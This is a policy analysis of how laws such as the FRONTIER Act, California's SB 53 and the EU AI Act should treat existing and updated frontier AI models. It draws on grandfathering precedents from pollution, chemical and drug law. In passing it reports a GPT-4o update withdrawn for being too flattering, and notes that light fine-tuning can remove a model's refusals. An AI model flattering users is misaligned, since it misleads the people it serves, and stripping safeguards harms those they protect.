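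A model can also become more capable after release, even if its weights stay the same. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews techniques such as better prompting, access to tools, and programs that have a model make many attempts and select the best. It also covers fine-tuning, which changes the weights but typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper compares these techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most gave as much improvement as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase.

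Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under California's threshold of 10^26. On a task where a new technique improves performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, it would perform like a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations, almost twice the threshold. The gain would apply only to that task, and the benchmarks in the review mostly measured ordinary skills such as mathematics and coding. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so later gains may be smaller. Still, a test done at release shows only what people could do with the model at that time, and an exempt model might not have been tested even then.

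An exemption also gives developers a reason to rush safety testing. Suppose a developer begins eight weeks of safety tests on 4 February 2027, with release planned for 1 April, and a new law will exempt every model released before 1 March. If the developer cuts the tests to three weeks, it can release the model on 25 February and avoid the law for as long as the model is on sale. The model would then get less testing than it would have without the law. Concern for its reputation might stop a developer from doing this, and drafters can remove the incentive by setting the cut-off at the date the bill was introduced.

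### The economics of changing the rules

Economists have argued for decades about who should bear the cost when the law changes. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, treated uncertainty about government action like other business uncertainty. On this view, a company that invests in a lightly regulated industry takes the risk of regulation, just as one that builds on a flood plain takes the risk of floods. Exempting the company from new rules gives it less reason to prepare for them. A developer that expected mandatory testing of its existing models would keep its weights and records in order, and might run the tests early.

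*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) is more favourable to exemptions because it considers what a company has already done to reduce risk. In its example, a factory has a safety device that keeps the risk of an accident causing $700,000 of harm at 7%. A new device would cut the risk to 5% but costs $20,000. Replacing the old device would reduce expected harm by only $14,000 (2% of $700,000), so the factory should keep the old one, even though a new factory should install the better device.

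The general rule is to exempt an existing company when

c + t > (p₁ − p₂) × h

where c is the cost of the new precaution, t is the cost of switching to it, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of harm under the old and new precautions, and h is the size of the harm. If the harm is $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk from 7% to 4%, replacement saves $27,000 and is worth making. If switching also means shutting the factory at a cost of $8,000, the total cost rises to $30,000 and the exemption is worthwhile again.

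Shavell's argument applies only to durable precautions, such as equipment that keeps reducing risk after a company has bought it. When a company has to repeat a precaution, its past efforts don't reduce the work needed now, so old and new companies should meet the same standard. His example is how often a company inspects a tank of toxic waste for leaks. Testing a model is much closer to inspecting a tank than to installing equipment. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, however, is a durable precaution, and adding it later could mean retraining the model.

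Shavell also considers companies that took no precaution because no rule required one. For them, the benefit of complying is the full reduction in risk, so only a high switching cost can justify an exemption. A developer that never tested its model for dangerous capabilities is in this position, and its switching cost is low if it still has the weights.

We can make the same comparison for AI with invented numbers. Suppose that testing an old model and fixing the problems found costs $3 million, and that the harm at stake is $1 billion, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would count property damage as catastrophic. Testing is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of harm by more than 0.3 percentage points. For an untested model that will stay in service for two more years, the reduction might be 0.5 points, worth $5 million. If the developer tested the model thoroughly at release,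 new tests might achieve only 0.1 points, worth $1 million. If the untested model will retire in six months, harm has a quarter of the time to occur, so the benefit falls to about $1.25 million. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but the comparison supports narrow exemptions for models with good recent test results and for models that the developer commits to withdrawing soon.

Shavell answers Kaplow's point about incentives by noting that, under a regulatory standard, the regulator had already chosen the company's precautions, so the company could not have prepared for the next rule by choosing better ones. This reply is less convincing for AI, because most developers chose their own precautions before any law applied. Shavell accepts in a footnote that exemptions could influence behaviour that regulation does not control.

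*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) examines how long exempt equipment stays in use. In its model, an owner runs a machine until rising maintenance costs use up the revenue it brings in. A rule that applies only to new machines makes replacements more expensive, so the owner keeps the old one longer. If old machines pollute more, a stricter rule on new ones can increase total pollution for a time.

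This happened with American cars. Stavins cites a 1982 study by Howard Gruenspecht, who estimated that stricter 1981 emission standards for new cars cut their sales by 2% to 5% over five years because people kept their old cars. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but after six years emissions of all three pollutants studied were lower. Stavins concludes that the problem is worst for equipment that lasts a long time and becomes obsolete slowly, a description that fits power plants much better than AI models.

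Such exemptions are also common for a political reason. Stavins points out that existing companies benefit when a rule raises costs for newcomers, and that companies that do not exist yet cannot lobby. In AI, a leading developer would have this advantage only briefly, because it has to release new models to keep its customers. But a start-up would still have to pay to test its first model while competing with exempt models.

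### Power plants under the Clean Air Act

The best-known exemption of this kind is in American air pollution law. The 1970 Clean Air Act set national emission limits for new power plants but exempted existing ones. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and for old ones undergoing major modifications. The process came close to requiring new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust.

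Lawmakers expected the old plants to close after about 30 years, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* that units that had started operating by 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide.

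The exemption explains only part of that gap. Coal supplied 93% of the old units' fossil-fuel electricity, while many newer units burn gas, which emits very little sulphur dioxide. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (2025), Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues tried to isolate the exemption's effect using data on state sulphur rules, which also affected old boilers. They found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. Those figures imply that about 1.6% of boilers retire each year with the exemption and 4% without it. At constant rates, half of a group of boilers would retire within 43 years with the exemption and 17 years without it. The extra sulphur dioxide caused damage of up to $2.5 billion a year.

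Ending the exemption proved difficult. Varadarajan (2003), in *Billboards and Big Utilities*, describes two 1998 Senate bills that would have brought the old plants under New Source Review, one of them within ten years. Congress passed neither. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that letting exempt plants modernise without meeting the new standards strengthens the incentive to keep them running, and that fairness cannot justify an exemption without significant limits. Shavell favours some exemptions but also thinks this one should have had a time limit or required plants to justify keeping it.

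AI developers should have much less incentive to keep old models in use than plant owners had to keep old plants. Government estimates cited by Bialek and colleagues put the cost of installing a scrubber on a medium-sized boiler at $25 million to $150 million, and scrubbers were also expensive to run. If testing added $5 million to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, the increase would be 1%, and few developers would keep selling last year's model to avoid that. Old plants are also usually dirtier than their replacements, whereas keeping people on an old model could lower some risks, even if its safeguards are worse, because it is usually less capable.

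An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification, and *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that this risk reduced investment in existing plants. An AI law could have a similar effect if it exempted a model only until its developer changed it. The developer might leave a known weakness in the safeguards alone, because fixing it could bring the whole model under the testing rule.

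### Chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reviewing chemicals in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The law let companies keep selling them without testing unless the agency intervened. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2006), the Government Accountability Office's testimony to a Senate committee, reports that by 2006 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of them, or about 0.3%. The agency had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, but had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new ones.

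The law let the EPA order tests, but the agency first had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and that people or the environment were substantially exposed. For a little-studied chemical, the EPA often needed the tests to get the evidence of risk. Each testing rule took between two and ten years. The EPA turned to a voluntary programme for about 2,800 chemicals that companies made in large volumes, but for more than 200 of them, companies did not agree to provide data.

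Restricting a chemical was harder still. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's ban on asbestos, finding that the agency had not adequately considered milder measures. Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) counts ten existing chemicals for which the EPA has completed regulations since then, with 42 at some stage of review. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*, the agency had finished little more than a dozen final risk evaluations since 2016 before it released six on the last day of 2025. A court-ordered deadline evidently helped it finish those six.

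A regulator of frontier AI would not face a backlog of this size, because there are dozens of such models at most. The burden of proof is a more serious concern, especially because models are replaced quickly. Suppose a law exempted existing models but let a regulator order tests if it could show evidence that a model posed a catastrophic risk. The developer would hold most of that evidence. If the order took two years, the EPA's best time, developers would retire most hosted models before anyone tested them. Requiring developers to test by a fixed date avoids this problem, because the regulator does not have to show evidence of risk first.

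### Drugs approved before 1962

American drug law, by contrast, applied a new requirement to products already on sale. From 1938, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress added a requirement to show that the drug worked, and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to apply it to drugs approved since 1938 on safety alone. About 4,000 of these were still on the market.

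The *Drug Amendments of 1962* exempted an older drug only if it was already on sale, was not legally a "new drug" and had no approved application under the 1938 law. The exemption lasted only while the company sold the drug for the uses on its existing label.

The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the rest. According to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, thirty panels of six experts each reviewed the companies' evidence on about 3,400 formulations, covering 16,000 approved uses, from 1966 to 1969. Only 12% of the drugs were effective for all the uses their makers claimed. Doctors had prescribed many of these products for years without discovering how many of the claims lacked support.

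The FDA took much longer to act on the findings. Citeline's *FDA's LIST OF DRUGS MARKETED WITHOUT APPROVED NDAs* reports that when a House committee questioned the agency in 1984, an estimated 1,800 prescription products still under this review were on sale. That was 22 years after the law passed and 15 years after the panels finished.

This is the most encouraging precedent for testing existing models. Outside experts got through more than a thousand formulations a year, though the companies had already gathered evidence for them to judge, and AI evaluators may not have that advantage. The delay came afterwards, when products could stay on the market until the agency reached a final decision on each. A developer would probably retire a model during a delay like that. A testing rule for AI could avoid the problem by letting developers continue to offer a model after a set date only if its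 tests were complete.

### Medical devices sold before 1976

When Congress began regulating medical devices in 1976, it told the FDA to sort the types already on sale into three classes by risk. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that only the highest-risk class would need FDA approval before sale. For the others, the manufacturer had to notify the agency at least 90 days before marketing, and a new device could enter the market if it was substantially equivalent to one already there.

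The FDA did not call for full approval of all the old high-risk device types at once, and until it did so for a given type, new devices of that type could also use the lighter route. In 1990 Congress told the agency to reclassify each type or set a schedule for requiring approval. The work was unfinished when the GAO examined the programme almost two decades later. In fiscal years 2003 to 2007, the FDA reviewed 342 submissions for high-risk devices through the lighter route and cleared 228 of them. According to a later GAO update, the agency had dealt with the last 26 types by December 2019, 43 years after the original law.

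The old devices had mostly gone by then, but new products had inherited their exemption. Rapid replacement does not prevent this, and in AI it could spread an exemption quickly. If a law let a developer treat each new version as a continuation of an exempt model, a few updates a year could extend the exemption long after the original model was withdrawn. The EU's grace period can pass to later versions in this way, but only until August 2027. A fixed end date limits the damage even if the law is too lenient about which versions count as continuations.

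### Whether testing an existing model is retroactive

Developers may object that a law covering existing models punishes them for releases that were lawful at the time. The American test for retroactivity comes from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*. Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work, and while her appeal was pending, Congress gave victims a new right to damages. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new right to her case because her employer's conduct came before the law.

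The Court said that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted", in a passage that Shavell quotes. But it also said that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets someone's plans. One of its examples was a ban on gambling that takes effect after someone has begun to build a casino. The ban hurts the builder, but it regulates gambling that has not yet happened.

*Landgraf* sets out a presumption about how to read statutes, which Congress can override by stating clearly that a law applies to past conduct. Even then, the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, though it allows more room for civil burdens. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Court let Congress make coal companies compensate miners for black lung disease even if the miners had left the industry before the law passed. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it struck down a duty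 to fund retired miners' health care as applied to a company that had stopped mining coal decades earlier. A duty to test a model that a company is still selling is far milder than the duties in either case.

EU law reaches a similar result through the principles of legal certainty and legitimate expectations. In *Racke* (1979), the Court of Justice held that a measure generally cannot take effect before it is published. Exceptions are allowed only if the measure's purpose requires an earlier date and the legitimate expectations of those affected are duly respected. However, new rules normally apply to the future effects of situations that began under the old ones, and businesses cannot expect rules to stay the same when lawmakers have the power to change them.

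A sudden change can still be unlawful. In *CNTA v Commission* (1975), the European Commission had abolished overnight a payment that protected exporters against currency swings. The Court held that the Commission could be liable for providing no transition for traders already committed to deals, unless an overriding public interest justified it. A developer with long-term customer contracts might make a similar argument against a testing rule that took effect the day after publication, but the argument would be much harder to make after a year's notice.

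The outcome therefore depends on what conduct the rule regulates. A law passed in 2027 that fined a developer for releasing an untested model in 2025 would penalize a completed act. A law that required the developer to test the same model by the end of 2027, or stop offering it, would regulate sales in 2028. This second law would use the release date to identify the model, but the developer could avoid any penalty by testing or withdrawing the model after the law passed.

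This distinction is harder to apply to open-weight models. If the developer took the download page down in 2026, a duty to test the model would be based largely on the earlier release, and the developer could more plausibly argue that the law was retroactive. Congress could probably still impose the duty if it said so clearly, especially if the cost was modest, but the presumption in *Landgraf* would weigh against reading the duty into a general testing rule.

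## Deciding when an updated model counts as a new one

Any law that exempts existing models needs to define when an updated model counts as new, because developers change their models often. For example, OpenAI offered software developers three dated versions of GPT-4o in 2024. In April 2025 it updated the version in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. All of these versions were called GPT-4o. If a law treated every update as a new model, an exemption would last a few weeks. If it went by the product's name, the exemption could last as long as the name stayed in use and cover far more capable versions, much as new medical devices inherited the exemption of old ones.

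The same criterion matters after an exemption ends, because it can also decide when a developer must repeat its safety tests or publish another report. Drafters usually call a change that triggers these duties a "substantial modification". The FRONTIER Act defines the term by how the developer deploys the model, while California's SB 53 leaves the definition largely to the developer. Under the EU's guidelines, whether a change qualifies depends on who makes it and how much computing it takes.

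### The FRONTIER Act: a change in deployment

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are opening the model to fine-tuning, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The developer would have to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys the change.

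The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for what counts. The bill sets no separate start date for the reporting duty, so if it became law on 1 March 2027, developers might have to rely on the bill's definition alone until 28 August.

Read literally, the definition leaves out training. If a developer trains a model for three more months and serves the improved weights to the same customers through the same interface, it has changed the model but arguably not its deployment. The bill also requires a report for a "new" model, but it does not define that word either. A developer that kept the old name could argue that the model was not new.

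Another clause suggests the opposite. The computing power counted towards the 10^26 threshold includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves substantial modifications. But SB 53 has almost the same sentence with "material modifications" instead, so the federal drafters may have copied it and substituted a term they had defined for another purpose.

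The Under Secretary's criteria could resolve the conflict, but a court might hold that training falls outside a definition about deployment. Congress would reduce that risk by writing "how such model is trained or deployed".

### SB 53: the developer's own test

SB 53 requires a transparency report for "new" and "substantially modified" models but defines neither term. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each large developer therefore writes its own test and must follow it. It can loosen the test later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't need a framework, so they may have no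 written test.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, called for a full reassessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed one. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as the amount of computation. The policy also called for a reassessment after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. SB 53 would not stop another developer from choosing a factor of ten and no time limit.

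### The EU: who makes the change

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider's versions from one large pre-training run count as one model, even if the provider merges sets of weights or uses quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. This would be a large loophole if the AI Act required tests only for new models, but the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The guidelines do not specify how long the intervals may be or which decisions are key.

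When another company changes the model, it becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is additional training that uses more than one third of the original training compute. It reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk at that level. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

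For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the one-third limit is about 6.7 × 10^25. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the systemic-risk threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24. The limit can therefore be twenty times stricter for customers of a developer that does not disclose its figure.

When a model is modified more than once, it is also unclear whether the "original model" in the one-third rule is the first model or the version being modified. Suppose company B adds 30% to a model's training compute, and company C then adds 30% to the total for B's version. C's addition is 39% of the first model's compute, which is above the one-third threshold, but only 30% of the compute for B's version, which is below it. If B's version counts as the original model for C, neither company becomes a provider, even though the final model has had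 69% more training compute than the first.

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to the State Assembly's analysis. That fixed amount is 30% of the compute used to train a model at the 10^26 threshold but only 3% for one trained with 10^27. The Commission prefers a relative limit because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. But a relative limit also allows the largest unexamined changes to the largest models. With a limit of one third, the cutoff for a model trained with 10^27 operations is more than three times California's compute threshold for a "frontier" model.

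### Whether an updated model keeps the EU grace period

The Commission extends the grace period to later versions of a model. A provider could therefore put off the testing duties until August 2027 if it could keep up with its competitors by applying reinforcement learning to an old base model.

The Court of Justice might disagree and hold that a heavily retrained version first offered in 2026 was a new model that had to comply at once. A recital of the AI Act says that general-purpose models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models", and it does not limit this to changes by outsiders. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act leaves unclear how much change creates a new model.

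Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written shortly before the guidelines, argued that every modified version of an exempt model should be exempt, whoever made it. The law firm said that any line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary, and that a company cannot properly document changes to a model whose own documentation is not yet due. The documentation argument is much weaker for safety tests, because a company can test whether a modified model helps with biological weapons without any paperwork on the original.

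The Commission did this only in part. An outside company that exceeds the one-third limit becomes the provider of the modified model. If it first offers that model after August 2025, it apparently gets no grace period, even if the original provider still has one. Companies below the limit do not become providers, so they do not need a grace period.

### One model, five changes

Suppose a large developer released a model in June 2025, in both the EU and the United States, after training it with 2 × 10^26 operations. In May 2027 the same developer makes one of the changes below. The table takes each text by itself and assumes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act is in force. (In practice that act would override SB 53.)

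| Change in May 2027 | FRONTIER Act: new report? | SB 53: new report? | EU guidelines: new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Further training with 10% of the original compute | Unclear; no, if only deployment counts | Depends on the developer's framework | No |
| (b) Further training with 40% | Unclear; yes, if the result counts as "new" | Depends on the framework | No |
| (c) Tools to act on computers | Yes, if the change calls for a risk assessment | Depends on the framework; the weights are unchanged | No |
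| (d) Release of the weights | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, unless the framework says so | No |
| (e) Distillation into a smaller model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations | No; the small model is below 10^26 | No, for the same reason | Probably not, but see below |

Releasing the weights is the one change the developer can never undo, yet SB 53 may not require a report for it, because the released model is identical to the one already on sale. In the EU, the provider would have no new obligations until its grace period ended in August 2027. After that, it would have to assess the risks of whatever version it was then offering.

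If an outside company carried out the 40% training, the EU would treat that company as the provider of a model with systemic risk, and the company would have to notify the Commission and evaluate the model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a company that added 8 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model would apparently fall outside the law.

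In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Both American texts count only the student's own training, so they don't cover the student, however much ability it gains from the teacher. The EU guidelines also leave out the teacher's training compute, although they count the computing used to generate private training data. Counted on its own, the student would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so it stays covered only if it is legally the same model as its teacher. The guidelines suggest that it is, because they list distillation among the ways a provider develops a model. If the student had its own large pre-training run, the provider could argue that this run started a new, less regulated model.

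*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and similar reuse can save up to ten times the training compute, and proposes counting that saving toward a model's total. The student model would then count as 8 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold but below the American one.

Updating an old model can also push it over the American threshold and bring it under the law for the first time. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model. An update that added 10% would bring the total to 8.8 × 10^25, still below the threshold, while one that added 40% would bring it to 1.12 × 10^26, which is above it. Three successive updates that each added 10% of the original amount would also cross the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^26. A developer therefore has to keep a running total for each line of versions.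 If it trained two versions separately, adding 1.5 × 10^25 operations to each, both would stay below the threshold at 9.5 × 10^25. Merging them would produce a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, if both additions count. They do under the EU guidelines, but the American texts do not mention merging.

### What each kind of trigger misses

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which examines rules for companies that modify other companies' models, suggests that a trigger should track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too much. No single trigger meets all four criteria.

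Compute is the easiest to measure, but some of the most dangerous changes take very little. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and training on harmless data can weaken them by accident. Pistillo and Villalobos find that fine-tuning improves general performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. Their examples also show large gains on narrow tasks, such as mathematics, with less than 10%. Helping with a biological weapon is also a narrow task, so a limit of one third looks much too high for deciding when an updated model counts as new.

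A developer can also stop just short of a compute limit or split the training into several updates. The Commission also accepts a 30% error in compute estimates, so a company that reported using 28% of the original compute might really have used 36%. Another way around the limit is to use more compute when the model answers questions instead of during training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

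A capability trigger tracks the risk more closely but, like S.5061's definition of a covered model, requires some testing before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Developers could use quick benchmarks, which many already run. The trigger would still miss a change that removed the model's safeguards or gave more people access to its weights without changing its abilities. A developer could also avoid setting it off by putting little effort into the tests.

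Changes in how a model is deployed are the easiest for outsiders to see. A regulator can learn from a product announcement that a model now controls a web browser, while only the developer knows how long it trained the model. But a rule that counts a model as new when its deployment changes can miss new weights if the interface stays the same, and it will cover many harmless features unless someone filters them out.

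A trigger that depends on how a model is changed gives companies a reason to switch methods. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives an example from the EU's separate rules on high-risk systems, under which a company that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's duties. The company could get the same effect by steering the model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system.

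A hypothetical example shows how many tests each trigger might cause. Suppose a developer makes 20 updates to one model in a year: 14 small rounds of tuning, one training run with 40% of the original compute, four new features, and one update that lets customers fine-tune the model. Three of these, each in a different quarter, raise catastrophic risk: the training run, a feature that lets the model operate a computer, and the fine-tuning access. Assume that the quick benchmarks catch every real gain in ability and give a false alarm on 5% of harmless updates.

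| Trigger for a full retest | Retests | Needless | Risky changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 20 | 17 | None |
| Compute: an update above one third | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Capability: quick benchmarks show a gain | About 3 | About 1 | 1 |
| Deployment: any new feature or form of access | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Calendar: every three months | 4 | 1 | None, but up to three months late |

The FRONTIER Act's condition that a change must call for a risk assessment could remove most of the needless tests in the deployment row. However, the developer would usually be the first to judge whether an assessment is needed, and it has a reason to decide that none is.

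### Planned changes and periodic retesting

Regulators of medicines and aircraft sort changes by size. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* explains that drug makers in the EU and the UK need only notify the regulator of minor changes but must get approval for major ones. A company that modifies a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft remains safe with the new part, and a fundamental redesign may require a new certificate. An AI law could likewise require quick tests after every update and full tests after the larger ones.

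Developers could also agree on some changes in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that the FDA can authorise a change plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then retrain the device's software without a new submission if it follows the plan and the result meets criteria set beforehand. The EU's rules for high-risk AI have a similar exception for changes the provider planned in its initial assessment. For a frontier model, a plan might allow monthly tuning as long as scores on biological and cyber tests stayed below set levels.

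The criteria would have to include more than one measure. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes hospital triage software whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness rules and explanations. Its accuracy stays the same, but the explanations become useless to doctors, who no longer think it is the same system. Ferrario would judge identity by a system's intended function and by whether it still meets its requirements for working properly, such as robustness and fairness. This test is harder to apply to a frontier model, which has no single intended function, but a plan could set separate limits for dangerous abilities and for how often the safeguards fail.

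Periodic retesting avoids having to define a new model. The developer tests whatever version it is offering on the due date, so it gains little by splitting or renaming updates. Retesting also catches risks that grow while the weights stay the same.

Existing texts contain parts of this approach. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The FRONTIER Act would require a very large developer's verifier to report at least every six months, and more often if the risks called for it. Neither clause requires anyone to run the tests again.

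Evaluators' capacity limits how often models can be fully retested. In the earlier example of evaluators who can complete 40 evaluations a year, testing 30 existing models every six months would take 60 evaluations a year. Testing them yearly would take 30, leaving ten for the 25 new models. Even with tests every six months, a risky update made at a random time would go untested for three months on average, and one made the day after a test would go untested for almost six.

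A drafter could combine a yearly test with a short list of changes that require an earlier one. The list should include opening the model to fine-tuning, giving it tools to act on computers, and further training that uses more than a set share of the original compute, perhaps the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning. The law should measure that share from the last version that had a full test. If it measured from the previous update instead, a developer could add 10% every quarter without triggering an early test, even though the second update would bring the total since the last full test to 20%. The list should also include releasing the weights, and that test must come before the release.

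## Setting test deadlines and reporting duties

Once a law settles which models and updates it covers, it has to set deadlines for the developer's duties. A developer may have to register, give notice of a large training run, open its model to outside testers, publish a report at release, report regularly on internal use, and report incidents. Outsiders can run their own tests only while the model is open to them. For the other duties, the regulator depends on what the developer has found and written down.

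### Registration and notice of training

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would create the first federal registry of frontier developers. Under the July text on LegiScan, a large developer would file a statement giving its names, offices, main owners and three contacts, and renew it at least once a year. A privately held developer would name every owner of 5% or more, but a publicly traded one would name only an owner of 50% or more. An investor with a 30% stake would therefore no longer be named after the company went public.

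The statement would not list the developer's models. S.5061, Warner's bill before the U.S. Congress, has the opposite gap, because its registry would list models but would not require information about who owns the provider. A provider could register a model the day before releasing it, so the registry would not help anyone schedule tests.

The EU AI Act requires notice much earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations. Suppose that on 1 March a provider approves a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations that will start on 1 April and last 90 days. The model will pass the threshold around the end of April, but the notice is due by 15 March, which gives the AI Office three and a half months to find evaluators before the run ends.

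SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and S.5061 require no such notice. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it need not tell anyone. A notice giving the planned dates and compute would take a developer very little work. The notice would have to be confidential, since competitors could use training dates to estimate when the next model is coming.

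### Access before release

Early notice helps testers plan, but the length of the access window limits what they can do. S.5061 requires at least 21 days, and a second bill from Sen. Mark Warner, from September 2026, sets the window at 45. The voluntary federal scheme sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offered five would also comply. Basic questions about how the scheme works were still open in August, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), in which Warner's office announced a letter from five Democratic senators.

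Suppose testers need three days to get a model running securely, five for automated tests, fifteen for experts to try to bring out dangerous abilities, and five to analyse and write up the results. That makes 28 days. The developer then takes ten days to fix the problems, and the testers take five more to check the fixes, for a total of 43 days.

A 21-day window ends before the experts have finished. With 30 days, the developer gets the results two days before release, when it can do little except postpone. Only the 45-day window leaves time to fix a problem and check the fix. These durations are invented, but the EU's Code of Practice also treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as an indication of adequate time for most evaluations.

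Some tests will take too long for any of these windows. A controlled trial that compares how well novices do laboratory work with and without a model's help can take months. The developer would have to start the trial on an early version of the model or rely on a trial of the previous model.

Long windows also have drawbacks. If a developer releases a model every 60 days, a 45-day window takes up three quarters of the cycle, and customers wait longer for improvements, including better safeguards. The developer may also already be using the model internally, which a pre-release access window does not restrict.

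S.5061 lets the developer release the model after 21 days whether or not the tests are finished. A law could instead bar release until testing is finished, but then a shortage of testers could delay the whole industry. Suppose a testing body can handle two models at a time, each for 28 days, and five developers submit models in the same week. It would finish two models after 28 days, two more after 56 and the last after 84, so a 45-day testing window would end with three of the five unfinished.

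Regulators in other fields often set a default waiting period and allow exceptions. In the United States, a drug company may begin a clinical trial 30 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency orders a hold. Companies planning a large merger must also wait 30 days, and the antitrust agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents. A testing law could let developers release a model after 30 days, with one two-week extension if the tester named a specific unfinished test in writing. The tester could not then delay a release merely by starting late.

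### The report published at release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires more detail in the release reports of large frontier developers than in those of smaller ones. A smaller developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions, but the report does not have to cover safety testing. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a model.

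The law does not set a minimum for what a summary must contain. A developer could write that it had tested for biological-weapons risk and that the model stayed below the threshold, without mentioning what tools the model could use, what it scored, or whether it had 50 attempts or 1,000. A drafter could easily fix this by requiring those details, along with the threshold and whether the model's refusals were switched off.

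The FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer, including smaller ones, to report the risk assessments it makes under its safety framework. Smaller developers do not need a framework, so one without a framework could truthfully report that it had made no such assessments.

Both texts allow the developer to publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders cannot raise a problem beforehand. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay publication if it first releases the model confidentially for security reasons and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security gets the report by the time of that confidential release. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send a fuller report to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim version.

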